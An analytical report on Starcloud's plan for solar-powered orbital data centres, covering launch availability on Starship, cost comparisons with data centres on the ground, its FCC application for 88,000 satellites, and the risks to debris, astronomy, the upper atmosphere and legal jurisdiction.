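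Foust reports that the industry is already worried about how much room Starlink, Starmind and NASA will leave on Starship for other customers. Starcloud has one advantage over most of those customers because Starcloud-3 should fit the narrow slot that Starship will have at first, while conventional satellites must wait for the larger door that SpaceX has offered.

SpaceX will probably sell launches to Starcloud once it has plenty available. The risk of not getting a launch is highest in 2028 and 2029, when Starcloud needs its first Starship flights and SpaceX will be trying to launch its own AI satellites.

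### If SpaceX has no room in 2029

Johnston acknowledged in August that failing to book any SpaceX launches in 2029 would be "challenging for us". Starcloud could reduce the harm by launching more Starcloud-2s before Falcon 9 closes to commercial customers. A satellite launched in late 2028 could work until about 2033 and earn money throughout the gap in launches. The company would have to book places soon, perhaps through a reseller. This would keep the business alive, but it would still be small, because 20 Starcloud-2s would together weigh nine tonnes and supply 160 kilowatts, less than a single Starcloud-3.

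Starcloud could also book flights on a second rocket, New Glenn. Engineers would have to change how the satellites are stacked and released, and check that they could withstand New Glenn's vibrations. That work would be much cheaper now, while the design can still change, than after the factory has started production. One New Glenn flight carrying 15 satellites would launch 3 megawatts, enough to find out whether the design works and whether customers want it.

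Starcloud could also put its computers on other companies' spacecraft, as it is already doing with the prototype that Firefly will carry to lunar orbit in 2028. Starcloud then doesn't have to find a launch itself, but someone else still does, and few spacecraft can spare the power for more than a handful of GPUs.

Otherwise Starcloud would have to wait, which it can probably afford. Fifty employees at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, a small part of the $250 million it has just raised. The factory is the greater financial risk. If Starcloud expanded production towards 100 satellites a week before securing launches, it would fill warehouses with satellites and tie up the money it needed to survive the delay. It would do better to build a few, leave out the chips until a launch date is firm, and increase output only as SpaceX or Blue Origin commits to flights.

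## What computing in orbit would cost

Even with its launches secured, Starcloud would have to sell computing at a price that competes with data centres on the ground. Chips make up most of that price and cost about the same in either place, so any savings from moving to orbit would have to come from the other costs.

### What both sides pay for

Van Berkel puts a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground at $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, of which $0.6 billion is electricity. Epoch AI's typical construction cost, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, is within that range. But van Berkel's figure for computing hardware, $12 billion to $20 billion, looks too low. Epoch AI puts it at $30 billion, and Forethought uses $25.6 billion. According to Particle.news' *Starcloud Plans Late-2026 Mission to Mine Bitcoin in Orbit*, Johnston has put GPUs at about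 $30,000 per kilowatt, or $30 billion per gigawatt.

The other costs differ almost completely:

| | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Power | grid connection or turbines, then electricity bills | solar panels and small batteries |
| Cooling | chillers, pumps and cooling towers | radiators and coolant loops |
| Housing | land and a building | satellite frame, shielding, thrusters |
| Delivery | trucks | rockets |
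| Upkeep | technicians and spare parts | replacement satellites and ground control |

A building outlasts several generations of chips, so its cost has to be spread over more years. Epoch AI does this with a capital recovery factor, the share of the upfront cost that an owner must earn each year to get the money back with a normal return. The factor is 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for buildings. Applied to the $14 billion that Epoch AI gives for everything except the computing hardware, it produces this yearly bill for one gigawatt on the ground:

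- building, power and cooling equipment: $14 billion × 0.13 = $1.8 billion
- electricity, staff, maintenance and taxes: $0.9 billion
- total without chips: $2.7 billion

That is $13.6 billion over five years. Forethought's equivalent figure for a data centre on the grid is $12 billion. The cost model in *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives about $13 billion. The cost on the ground is therefore fairly well established, and most of the disagreement is about satellites.

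### The launch bill

At 15 kg per kilowatt, one gigawatt of Starcloud-3s would weigh 15,000 tonnes. The last column uses 32 kg per kilowatt, the figure for a 200-kilowatt satellite built from parts closer to existing hardware.

| Launch price per kg | One three-tonne Starcloud-3 | 1 GW at 15 kg per kW | 1 GW at 32 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $4.5 million | $22.5 billion | $48 billion |
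| $500 | $1.5 million | $7.5 billion | $16 billion |
| $250 | $750,000 | $3.75 billion | $8 billion |
| $50 | $150,000 | $0.75 billion | $1.6 billion |

Van Berkel estimates only $2 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $200 a kilogram, because he uses Musk's target of 10 kg per kilowatt. Starcloud's own figure for weight per kilowatt gives $3 billion at the same price.

Analysts disagree on what a launch costs now. Forethought and BCG use $1,500 a kilogram, but Turyshev uses a public Falcon 9 price of about $3,400 and the consultancy Bain uses $600. The public price is based on what a customer pays for a whole rocket. Bain's figure would make a full Falcon 9 flight cost about $14 million, which looks more like SpaceX's own cost than a price it would charge.

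Building the satellites would add to the cost of launching them. Johnston told McKinsey that infrastructure in orbit could cost less than $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the ground in the United States, because it needs no backup power, chillers or cooling towers. He did not say whether the $5 million figure includes launch. If it doesn't, a Starcloud-3 without its chips would cost about $1 million, or $333 per kilogram.

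That would be very cheap for a spacecraft. In Nishball and colleagues' example, a small satellite launched in 2026 with 30.5 kilowatts of computing costs about $1.5 million, excluding chips and launch, or nearly $50 million per megawatt. Mass production should cut this cost substantially, but Starcloud needs a tenfold reduction.

If hardware costs $5 billion per gigawatt and launch costs $250 a kilogram, the total is $8.75 billion. Spread evenly over a five-year life, that is $1.75 billion a year, or about $2.1 billion with a normal return for investors. The table applies Epoch AI's factor for servers to Starcloud's target hardware cost and to three times that cost.

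| Launch price per kg | Yearly cost per GW, hardware at $5 billion | Yearly cost per GW, hardware at $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $6.6 billion | $9.0 billion |
| $250 | $2.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $50 | $1.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Ground, for comparison | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |

If Starcloud meets its target for hardware costs, launch prices will determine whether computing in orbit is cheaper than on Earth. If the hardware costs three times as much as the target, orbit would be more expensive even with free launches, because the hardware alone would cost $3.6 billion a year. The cost of satellites therefore matters at least as much as launch prices, which have been the main focus of public discussion.

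### What the studies find

The table compares the main forecasts. Turyshev states his satellite weight, and the other weights are calculated from each study's launch costs or number of flights.

| | What it compares | Satellite weight per kW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | five-year cost of 1 GW | about 41 kg in its slow scenario | orbit level at about $100 per kg |
| Nishball and colleagues | cost of one GPU for an hour | about 33 kg in 2026 | over four times the ground cost now, level around 2040 |
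| Turyshev | upfront cost without chips | 40 kg | launch and satellite together must cost $250 to $1,000 per kg |
| BCG | 20-year cost of 1 MW | about 20 kg | 2.5 to 3 times the ground cost now, about 1.5 times in ten years |
| Bain | cost per kW of a 100 MW constellation | about 23 kg | 1.5 times the ground cost now, possibly lower by the mid-2030s |

Forethought has three break-even prices, which are easy to confuse. The highest, about $250 a kilogram, concerns only the power supply. Forethought compares a Starlink-type solar array with an off-grid system of solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine. For each kilowatt of continuous power, the ground system costs $5,590, while the array costs $1,198 to build and weighs 17.56 kg. The two are level when:

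**($5,590 − $1,198) ÷ 17.56 kg = $250 per kg**

At the lowest launch price, about $50 a kilogram, solar power in orbit becomes cheaper than any current source on the ground, including those that feed the grid. At the middle price, about $100, the whole data centre costs the same in orbit as on the ground. Forethought puts the five-year cost of one gigawatt, including chips, at $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion on the ground. In orbit, the cost is $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 a kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Cheaper launches explain only part of the fall, because the $100 and $50 cases also assume servers 17% and 54% lighter than those on the ground.

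Nishball and colleagues project costs forward from current technology. They calculate that renting out an Nvidia B300 GPU costs $2.37 an hour on the ground and $8.64 in orbit. Accounting for radiation faults and spare chips raises these figures to $2.49 on the ground and $10.91 in orbit. For a large language model, that means about $135 per billion tokens on the ground and $590 in orbit. They expect the gap to narrow to about 30% by the early 2030s and close around 2040, although their subtitle says the late 2030s. In a second scenario, based on Musk's arguments, the costs are nearly equal by the early 2030s. The main change in that scenario is that new capacity on the ground becomes scarce and expensive, so the gap narrows partly because ground costs rise.

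Turyshev does not forecast a date. He sets a condition that any orbital data centre has to meet:

**(L + B) × m ≤ C**

If a satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt of computing and infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 per kilowatt, launching and building the satellite can together cost no more than $250 per kilogram if orbit is to match the ground on cost. If ground infrastructure costs $40,000 per kilowatt, the limit is $1,000 per kilogram. Every extra $1,000 per kilowatt for data links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

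The two consultancies publish less of their working, and some of their figures are hard to reconcile. BCG puts the 20-year cost of a megawatt in orbit at $660 million to $750 million and says GPUs account for roughly half. That would be $330 million to $375 million, more than the $230 million to $300 million it gives for an entire data centre on the ground. BCG must therefore assume an orbital operator buys far more chips, probably because one failure can force it to retire a whole satellite. In BCG's model, cutting the failure rate from 30% to 10% lowers the future cost of computing in orbit from 1.8 to 1.5 times the cost on the ground.

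Bain says one gigawatt would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 flights. At 23 tonnes a flight and $600 a kilogram, launching 100 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion. That is half what the chips would cost at Epoch AI's prices, although Bain says the launch would cost more than the computing hardware.

The studies also differ on how much computing will be done in orbit. Forethought expects orbit to have no meaningful share before 2030 but thinks it could take much or even most of the new capacity in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, about 4 gigawatts are launched in 2031. In its fast one, up to 100 gigawatts are operating by the end of 2030. The fast scenario requires Starship to be rapidly reusable by 2027 and to fly more than 10,000 times in a year soon afterwards, which looks out of reach after four flights in 2026. BCG expects orbital data centres to take 10% to 15% of the AI data centre market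 by 2040 despite their higher cost, mostly for work that doesn't need an immediate answer.

### Why the results differ so much

Weight per kilowatt is the most obvious cause, because it multiplies the launch price. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026) estimates 21.3 to 77.6 kg per kilowatt, with a reference design of 41.4. Starcloud's 15 kg is below that range. Under Turyshev's condition, a weight of 15 kg per kilowatt raises the limit on launch and construction costs from between $250 and $1,000 a kilogram to between $667 and $2,667.

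Forethought's estimate differs from Nishball and colleagues' even more on the cost of building the satellite. After launch costs, Forethought's most expensive orbital case leaves roughly $8 billion per gigawatt for satellite hardware, including its 38% allowance for dead chips. Nishball and colleagues' 2026 satellite would cost about six times as much per kilowatt. Forethought in effect assumes that factories already produce large satellites cheaply, while Nishball and colleagues assume that this will take time. Nobody has mass-produced a satellite of this kind, so Nishball and colleagues' approach is the better guide to the next few years.

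Satellite lifetime has a similarly large effect on cost. In Nishball and colleagues' example, equipment other than the chips costs eight times as much upfront in orbit as on the ground, but 17 times as much per hour, because it lasts five years, while a building lasts 15. Their forecast of cost parity around 2040 assumes that, from 2032, robots and other improvements extend satellite life to ten years. Starcloud plans to replace its satellites instead of repairing them, so its design would not benefit.

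Turyshev's basic condition leaves out this difference, an omission that favours orbit, and the price of electricity, an omission that favours the ground. He accounts for hardware lifetime in a separate formula for failures. Under that formula, a 10% annual failure rate adds 27% to the cost of computing over five years, or 93% if better chips on the ground also reduce the value of old ones by 20% a year. The higher figure overstates orbit's disadvantage, since an operator on the ground also owns ageing chips.

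Comparing orbit with a different ground system can also reverse the result. An off-grid solar system without a gas turbine needs enough batteries for several days of bad weather, and Forethought puts its cost at $20,307 per kilowatt, including $14,000 for batteries. Against that system, the Starlink-type array would break even at almost $1,100 a kilogram instead of $250. The $250 figure applies to developers who can buy a turbine.

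### How much cheap energy is worth

Epoch AI's model supports Masayoshi Son's objection that electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost. It puts the total cost of one gigawatt at $8.5 billion a year. Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of that, or 7%, assuming 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads. If orbit saved only the cost of electricity, it would save $3 billion over five years. That would pay to launch a gigawatt of Starcloud-3s at $200 a kilogram, but leave nothing to build them.

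Other assumptions matter far more than the electricity bill. In Epoch AI's model, the data centre costs $13 billion a year if its computing hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill.

Nishball and colleagues assume that investors will initially want a 15% return on orbital projects and 10.3% on ground ones, because orbit is riskier. The higher return adds about 19 cents per GPU-hour to the cost of the chips, while the entire running cost of the ground data centre, electricity included, is 21 cents. It would therefore cancel out nearly all the benefit of free power.

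Starcloud's early publicity left out the cost of chips. According to The Innovator's *Startup Of The Week*, the company estimated that energy for a 40-megawatt cluster over ten years would cost $167 million on the ground and $8.2 million in space. The chips for such a cluster would cost about $1.2 billion at Johnston's price, and the company would probably have to buy them twice in that time.

The $8.2 million is also far too low. At Starcloud-3's weight per kilowatt, 40 megawatts of satellites would weigh 600 tonnes, so the money would cover their launch only at less than $14 a kilogram, with nothing left to build them. Forethought estimates that fuel and ground operations alone will keep Starship's launch price from falling below about $13 a kilogram, and it calls Starcloud's published estimates overly optimistic.

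Cheap energy would matter more for computing with cheap chips. Starcloud plans to carry bitcoin-mining chips on Starcloud-2, and Johnston says they cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, a thirtieth of the price of GPUs. A kilowatt of these chips uses about $3,700 of electricity in five years at Epoch AI's price, so power is the main expense. But that electricity still costs less than the $5,000 per kilowatt that Starcloud hopes its satellite hardware will cost.

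Orbit would replace the building, cooling and grid connection as well as the energy supply, so counting only energy understates the potential savings. Together, these four items cost $2.7 billion a year per gigawatt, just over a quarter of the annual total when Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion for computing hardware is included. A satellite that cost nothing to build, launch or operate would cut a customer's bill by that share, and a real one would save a good deal less.

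### What an earlier start is worth

Starcloud's better argument is that customers will pay extra to get power sooner. Nishball and colleagues estimate that bringing 200 megawatts online six months early is worth $400 million to $500 million, because each megawatt can earn $12 million to $13 million a year from AI cloud contracts. That is $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt, which for a Starcloud-3 would cover about $150 a kilogram of the launch price. A two-year head start could pay for the whole launch at $500 a kilogram.

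But a developer can also avoid the grid queue on the ground by running its own generators. Nishball and colleagues put the infrastructure for such a data centre at $15 million to $20 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the grid. The extra few million dollars per megawatt buys most of the speed that Starcloud is offering. Orbital data centres would have to beat projects like xAI's Memphis data centre, which Forethought notes opened in 122 days.

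Early power is also useless without chips. Nishball and colleagues conclude that chip production has replaced power as the main limit on AI, and that it will stay tight until new factories bring some relief around 2032 to 2034. They expect data centre capacity outside China to grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 gigawatts in 2030, faster than chipmakers can fill it. If they are right, customers will have little reason to pay extra for orbit during Starcloud-3's first years. That would change if local opposition, turbine shortages or regulation slowed construction on the ground much more than they expect.

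### What Starcloud-3 would have to achieve

Johnston says computing in orbit will become competitive at a launch price of around $500 a kilogram. At that price, he told Sequoia Capital, launch costs less than the land, batteries and extra solar cells that a solar farm needs on the ground. He said the break-even was moving closer to $1,000 as land with permits became more expensive. Like Forethought's $250, his figure comes from comparing power supplies. It is reasonable for power alone, and the same calculation with Forethought's lighter solar array gives about $570. But Starcloud also has to launch radiators, computers and everything else on the satellite.

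The $500 figure also fits Johnston's other numbers. At that price, launch would cost $7.5 million per megawatt, and his $5 million for infrastructure brings the total to $12.5 million, within the range he gives for data centres on the ground. But this compares a satellite that lasts five years with a building that lasts at least 15. The table starts from his figure and adds one correction at a time, keeping his estimates of weight and hardware cost.

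| Correction | Break-even launch price per kg |
|---|---|
| None (Johnston's figure) | $500 |
| Count running costs on the ground, and spread each side's costs over its lifetime | about $420 |
| Add 25% more satellites to make up for chips that fail | about $270 |
| Count only 180 of the 200 kilowatts as computing | about $210 |
| Add ground control and communications | about $70 |

The last correction uses Nishball and colleagues' forecast that operating satellites will cost about 15 cents per GPU-hour by the mid-2030s, or $0.7 billion a year per gigawatt. A very large fleet might cost less to operate, and Starcloud could then afford a launch price between $70 and $210. Forethought's figure of $100 and the $50 to $100 that Bain considers necessary are in or near this range, although both are based on heavier satellites. Forethought associates $100 with flying each Starship about ten times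 and $50 with about 25 flights.

But these are SpaceX's costs, and Starcloud will also have to pay SpaceX a profit. The estimate for launching K2 Space's satellite on Starship implies a price of about $300 a kilogram. At that price, with every correction in the table except the last, the total cost of Starcloud-3, including chips, would be about 5% higher than that of a data centre on the ground. Customers in a hurry might well accept the extra cost. Johnston conceded to McKinsey that Starcloud may have higher costs than SpaceX, but he expects to undercut the other large cloud companies.

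The result depends just as much on the satellite. If it weighed 6.4 tonnes and cost $3 million without its chips, the total cost would be about 55% higher than on the ground at a launch price of $300 a kilogram. Starcloud therefore has to keep Starcloud-3 near three tonnes and $1 million, and keep it working for at least five years. Its chips also have to fail no more often than they do on Earth, which Johnston calls "very, very important".

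Starcloud would also have to charge much more than Johnston has suggested. Technology Magazine's *Starcloud Hits US$1.1bn to Solve AI’s ‘Brutal’ Power Crisis* gives a target power cost of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and The Innovator reported that Starcloud expected to charge less than half a cent. Johnston described to GeekWire a contract for 10 gigawatts over five years from 2032 at 3 cents, worth $13.1 billion. At 3 cents, a Starcloud-3 running continuously would earn about $260,000 in five years, a quarter of the $1 million Starcloud hopes to spend on its hardware. To break even on the hardware and a launch at $250 a kilogram, Starcloud would have to charge about 20 cents. That could still be competitive, because power, cooling and a building on the ground together cost about 31 cents per kilowatt-hour.

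## Licences, crowded orbits and legal control

Starcloud also needs permission from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it can launch its full constellation. The FCC attaches rules about space debris to its radio licences.

### What Starcloud asked for

Starcloud (2026) applied on 4 February 2026 to operate up to 88,000 satellites at altitudes of 600 to 850 km, in layers up to 50 km thick. The satellites would be identical apart from their onboard computers. The filing gives few details of the satellites' size and mass (isstracker.pl, *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*), which makes the risks hard to judge.

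Starcloud wants very little radio spectrum, because nearly all its data would travel by laser through other companies' networks, such as Starlink and Amazon Leo. Radio would be a backup for controlling the satellites, mainly just after launch and at the end of their lives. The FCC has to rule on the system, but the difficult questions are about collisions, astronomy and pollution, which are not its speciality.

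Starcloud's *Waiver Requests* seek exemptions from four of the FCC's usual requirements:

- **Processing round:** the FCC normally considers applications for the same frequencies together, so that the first applicant cannot shut out the rest.
- **Deadlines:** a company must launch half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine.
- **Bond:** a company must post a financial guarantee, which rises to $5 million, that it will meet the deadlines.
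- **Technical form:** Starcloud wants to describe a few representative orbits and antenna settings instead of every combination.

Starcloud argues that the first three rules exist to stop companies hoarding frequencies, and that it cannot hoard any because it would accept interference from others and cause none. That is a fair argument about radio, but 88,000 satellites would also take up a lot of room in orbit. Starcloud also has a practical reason to want the deadlines waived, because at its factory's target of 100 satellites a week, it would finish about 31,000 in six years, short of the required 44,000.

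The $5 million bond matters less than either side suggests. The American Astronomical Society (2026) opposes the waiver because it sees bonds as a check that an operator can afford to manage its satellites. But this bond is only 2% of Starcloud's August round, and at $57 per satellite it would pay for almost no cleanup.

To show that its plans are serious, Starcloud told the FCC it had letters of interest worth $13.1 billion from large cloud companies. That is the same sum as the 10-gigawatt contract Johnston described to GeekWire. A letter of interest does not normally commit anyone to buy. Starcloud also told the FCC that orbit would be the most cost-effective place for computing "this decade", a forecast that none of the independent cost studies supports.

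### From acceptance to a ruling

The FCC accepted Starcloud's application for filing on 13 March 2026, which means only that it passed an initial review. The agency can still return an application that breaks its rules, according to the FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing*, a notice covering a rival's application. Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) reported that the agency had "accepted the scheme", which sounds like approval.

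Outsiders then had 30 days to comment or ask the FCC to refuse the application. After that, the company responds and the objectors can answer. In SpaceX's case, the FCC allowed ten days for responses and seven more for answers. The agency can then approve the application, approve it with conditions, postpone part of the decision or refuse.

No ruling on Starcloud's application had been reported by early December. SpaceX received its ruling on 25 November, eight months after the last exchange of arguments in its case. If Starcloud's takes about as long, it would come around the end of 2026.

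The FCC's ruling on SpaceX is the best guide to what Starcloud can expect. The 14-page order came with conditions, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX has until 2038 to launch half the constellation and until 2040 to finish. The FCC therefore relaxed its deadlines but did not drop them. On the same terms, Starcloud would need 44,000 satellites in orbit after 12 years, but its factory could sustain only about 26,000.

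Another condition could hurt Starcloud sooner. SpaceX still has to satisfy the FCC about debris before it can use orbits above 600 km, which affects four of its six proposed altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). SpaceX can begin in the lower bands, but Starcloud's range starts at 600 km. If the FCC applied the same condition to Starcloud, the company could receive a licence and still have to wait to use it.

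The FCC has also eased its rules since Starcloud applied, with an overhaul of satellite licensing in July 2026. Its draft order removed the bond for constellations outside a processing round, simplified the deadlines and allowed conditional approvals. The FCC described the adopted version as a "licensing assembly line". It is unclear how the new rules affect applications already pending, but the agency evidently has some sympathy with Starcloud's view of bonds.

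The FCC looks likely to approve Starcloud's plan with conditions, since it has already approved part of a plan more than ten times as large. Starcloud's launches need permission too. Forethought wrote in May that the Federal Aviation Administration's site approvals limited Starship to 145 launches a year. Even if Starcloud used every launch to carry 33 satellites, it could maintain a fleet of only about 24,000. Forethought thinks the agency will probably raise the limit, because the current administration strongly supports commercial space, but a later one might be stricter.

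### Small risks multiplied by 88,000

The Secure World Foundation, an American non-profit that works on the sustainable use of space, submitted its *SWF Filing* (2026) to the FCC on 10 April. It asked the agency to deny or postpone all the waivers until Starcloud provided enough technical detail to assess the whole constellation, but did not ask it to refuse the application. It also recommended approval in phases, with Starcloud required to show good results before each expansion, and a separate inquiry into very large constellations.

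Its main argument is that the FCC's safety limits apply to one satellite at a time. A small risk per satellite can add up to a large one across the constellation. The table applies three of the limits to the 17,600 satellites that Starcloud would replace each year.

| Limit for one satellite | Result if all 17,600 only just met it |
|---|---|
| 99% chance of leaving orbit as planned | 176 failures a year |
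| 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object | about 18 collisions a year |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of a casualty on the ground | about 1.8 casualties a year |

The table's figures are upper limits, not forecasts. The FCC lets operators count the collision risk as zero while a satellite can steer, and Starcloud is aiming for a 99.9% disposal rate, which would cut failures to about 18 a year. But the table supports the foundation's point that a company could meet every limit and still cause unacceptable damage.

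The foundation's proposal for phased approval is sensible. It would barely restrict Starcloud, because a licence for the first few thousand satellites would cover several years of growth. The FCC would also get evidence about failure rates before tens of thousands of satellites were in orbit.

### Collision cascades

A collision in orbit can break two satellites into thousands of fragments, each capable of wrecking another satellite. A 1 kg fragment hitting at 10 km a second carries about 50 million joules, compared with about 3,000 for a shotgun blast, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026).

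If enough objects share an altitude, collisions produce fragments faster than drag from the thin upper atmosphere can remove them. The amount of debris then keeps growing even if nobody launches anything more. This is called a collision cascade, or Kessler syndrome, after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler, who described it in 1978. A cascade would probably take years or decades to make an orbit unusable.

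Debris stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes because the air thins quickly with height. At 500 km it usually falls within a few years, but at 850 km it can stay up for decades or longer. In 2009 a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided at about 790 km, within Starcloud's proposed range, and left around 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Starcloud calls its proposed altitudes "lightly used", but the Secure World Foundation points out that there is no agreed measure of that. SpaceX and Cowboy Space have also applied for parts of the same range.

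Starcloud's safety plans, filed before the objections arrived, address some of them. The company would test each satellite at a lower altitude first, so that any that failed early would fall out of orbit quickly. According to Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, satellites would steer away whenever the chance of a collision exceeded 1 in 100,000, a stricter threshold than the usual 1 in 10,000. Each satellite would have a propulsion system with two levels of backup.

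Starlink shows that automatic avoidance can work for thousands of satellites. SpaceX makes more than 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 per satellite, according to Forethought. At that rate, 88,000 satellites would make over three million a year, about six a minute. Computers can handle that many, provided all operators share their satellites' accurate positions and don't move them unexpectedly.

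The weak point is satellites that can no longer steer. Starcloud calculates that a satellite that failed at 850 km would take 16.2 years to fall, while the FCC normally wants satellites out of orbit within five years of finishing their work. If 1% of satellites failed, all at that height, the full constellation could eventually leave about 2,800 dead satellites in orbit at once. Meeting Starcloud's 99.9% target, which means a failure rate of 0.1%, would cut this to fewer than 300. The company could reduce the number further by using the lower part of its altitude range, but its satellites would then spend more time in the Earth's shadow.

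In its main application, Starcloud promises "controlled atmospheric re-entry", which means steering a satellite so that any surviving pieces fall in an empty area, usually an ocean. In its debris report, the company plans on uncontrolled re-entry, though it will attempt a controlled one. The difference matters less if the satellites burn up completely, as Starcloud says they will, but at three tonnes each they are much harder to burn up than the 60 kg satellite it has flown.

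Starcloud also says that its satellites will contain liquids that would remain as droplets if they leaked. The company may have left out the word "not", because water and ammonia, the most likely coolants, would evaporate. If the statement is correct, a punctured radiator could create a cloud of small debris. Soviet nuclear-powered satellites leaked liquid-metal coolant in the 1980s, and some of the droplets are still in orbit.

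### The effect on astronomy

The American Astronomical Society, which has more than 8,500 members, asked the FCC on 13 April to refuse the application in its current form. At a minimum, it wanted the agency to wait for an independently verified study of the constellation's effects on astronomy.

The society objects to the orbit itself. A dawn-dusk satellite can leave a bright streak across a telescope's images whenever it is above the horizon in a dark sky, whereas most other low satellites disappear into the Earth's shadow soon after dusk. Starcloud told the FCC that its system was "not economically viable at scale" without the near-constant sunlight this orbit provides, so it cannot easily choose a different one.

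The society overstates the problem for most large optical telescopes when it says that the satellites would be lit all night for many observatories. By Marcy's geometry, dawn-dusk satellites at 500 km drop below the horizon about 90 minutes after sunset, except at high latitudes. At 850 km, they would set a little under two hours after sunset at the equator and a little over two hours after sunset at the latitude of the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. They would return for a similar period before sunrise. Astronomers would still lose useful time, because they use those hours to search for asteroids close to the Sun's direction.

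Marcy's paper gives more dramatic figures, but for data centres with solar arrays 4 km across, like the one in Starcloud's 2024 white paper. Each would look nearly as wide as the Moon and shine about 100 times as brightly as the brightest stars. It would hide stars and planets for a few seconds as it passed in front of them, and people could see it even in a blue sky near sunrise and sunset. Nobody has applied to launch anything like this, and the 88,000 satellites would be far smaller.

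His method can still give a rough estimate of Starcloud-3's brightness. He starts from a Starlink satellite with 105 square metres of solar panel and a magnitude of 6 to 7.5. Lower magnitudes are brighter, and people can see objects down to about magnitude 6 in a dark sky. Starcloud-3 would probably have about 1,000 square metres of panel. If brightness rises in proportion to area, its magnitude would be roughly 4 to 6 after allowing for its higher orbit. Individual satellites would look like faint stars. The estimate assumes that Starcloud dims its satellites as effectively as SpaceX does.

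The satellites would also emit infrared light and stray radio waves. Each Starcloud-3 would radiate about 200 kilowatts of heat, and the society fears that the combined glow would blind sensitive infrared telescopes, though it does not estimate the brightness. The radio problem is better documented. Van Berkel cites observations by LOFAR, a European radio telescope, which picked up unintended radio noise from three Starlink satellites in 30 seconds. Satellites carrying powerful computers could be noisier, but shielding might help, and engineers can measure the noise on the ground before launch.

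Starcloud says it will work with astronomers and use "established brightness mitigation measures", but it gives no brightness limit. The society notes that such measures have reduced but not eliminated the effects of other companies' satellites. The FCC could require Starcloud to sign a coordination agreement with the National Science Foundation, as it has required other operators to do. A binding limit on brightness and radio noise would protect astronomy better than a promise to cooperate.

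### Metal in the upper atmosphere

Starcloud plans to let its old satellites burn up in the atmosphere. If they burn up completely, they don't endanger people on the ground, but their metal remains in the air, mostly as fine particles of aluminium oxide. If 17,600 satellites re-entered each year at three tonnes each, their total mass would be about 53,000 tonnes a year.

Van Berkel describes how the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration simulated 10,000 tonnes of material re-entering the atmosphere each year. In the simulation, the resulting particles gathered between 10 and 30 km up, at latitudes beyond 30 degrees in both hemispheres. They changed temperatures higher in the atmosphere by up to 1.5 °C and weakened the ozone hole that forms each spring.

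Starcloud's full constellation would bring down more than five times as much material as the simulation assumed. Even the 26,000 satellites its factory could sustain would exceed that amount, at about 15,600 tonnes a year. The comparison is rough because solar cells, carbon fibre and copper do not turn into aluminium oxide. If a third of each satellite were aluminium and all of it burned, the full constellation would produce about 33,000 tonnes of oxide a year. The effect may not grow in proportion to the mass, so the simulation's results cannot simply be multiplied by five.

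Other evidence suggests that the metal particles could worsen the ozone hole rather than weaken it. The American Astronomical Society cites research suggesting that they help ice form in the stratosphere, which can create the polar clouds on which ozone-destroying reactions take place. Scientists do not yet know how large the overall effect would be or whether it would be harmful. This uncertainty is a good reason to study the effect before approving the full constellation, though the first few hundred satellites would add very little metal.

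Forethought suggests moving dead satellites to a higher "graveyard" orbit if the particles prove dangerous. This would take more fuel, and adding 17,600 satellites a year would soon create a debris problem there.

Starcloud argues that orbital data centres are better for the environment overall because they avoid the pollution from power stations. Forethought broadly agrees about carbon emissions. It estimates that building and replacing a constellation emits 20 to 45 times less carbon than running data centres on a gas-powered grid, but only two to five times less than running them on solar panels with some gas backup. A data centre on the ground run entirely on renewable energy would be cleaner than either.

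### Which country is responsible

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise their activities. The country that registers a satellite also keeps legal jurisdiction over it, so American law would apply to a Starcloud satellite on the American register much as it does to an American ship at sea.

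The 1972 Liability Convention makes a satellite's "launching state" liable for damage it causes. This can be the country that launches the satellite, pays for the launch or provides the territory or launch site. The launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft regardless of fault. For damage in orbit, it pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Fault would be hard to prove after a collision between two satellites, especially as there are no binding international rules on which one should move.

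Governments have rarely used this system. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A constellation of 88,000 satellites could lead to far more disputes, and although Starcloud would earn the profits, the US government would face the claims.

The United States also has no agency that clearly oversees computing in orbit. The FCC has taken on much of the supervision through its radio licences. A presidential order has directed the Department of Commerce to develop a process for new space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover. The Secure World Foundation thinks these could include orbital data centres, and it wants the FCC to withhold full approval of such large constellations until the agencies' responsibilities are clearer.

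### Could an operator escape regulation?

Forethought briefly raises the possibility that AI developers could exploit unclear jurisdiction over computers in space. Shipping companies already register vessels in countries with light rules. A developer might do the same with its satellites and use them to train or run a model that its home government would not allow.

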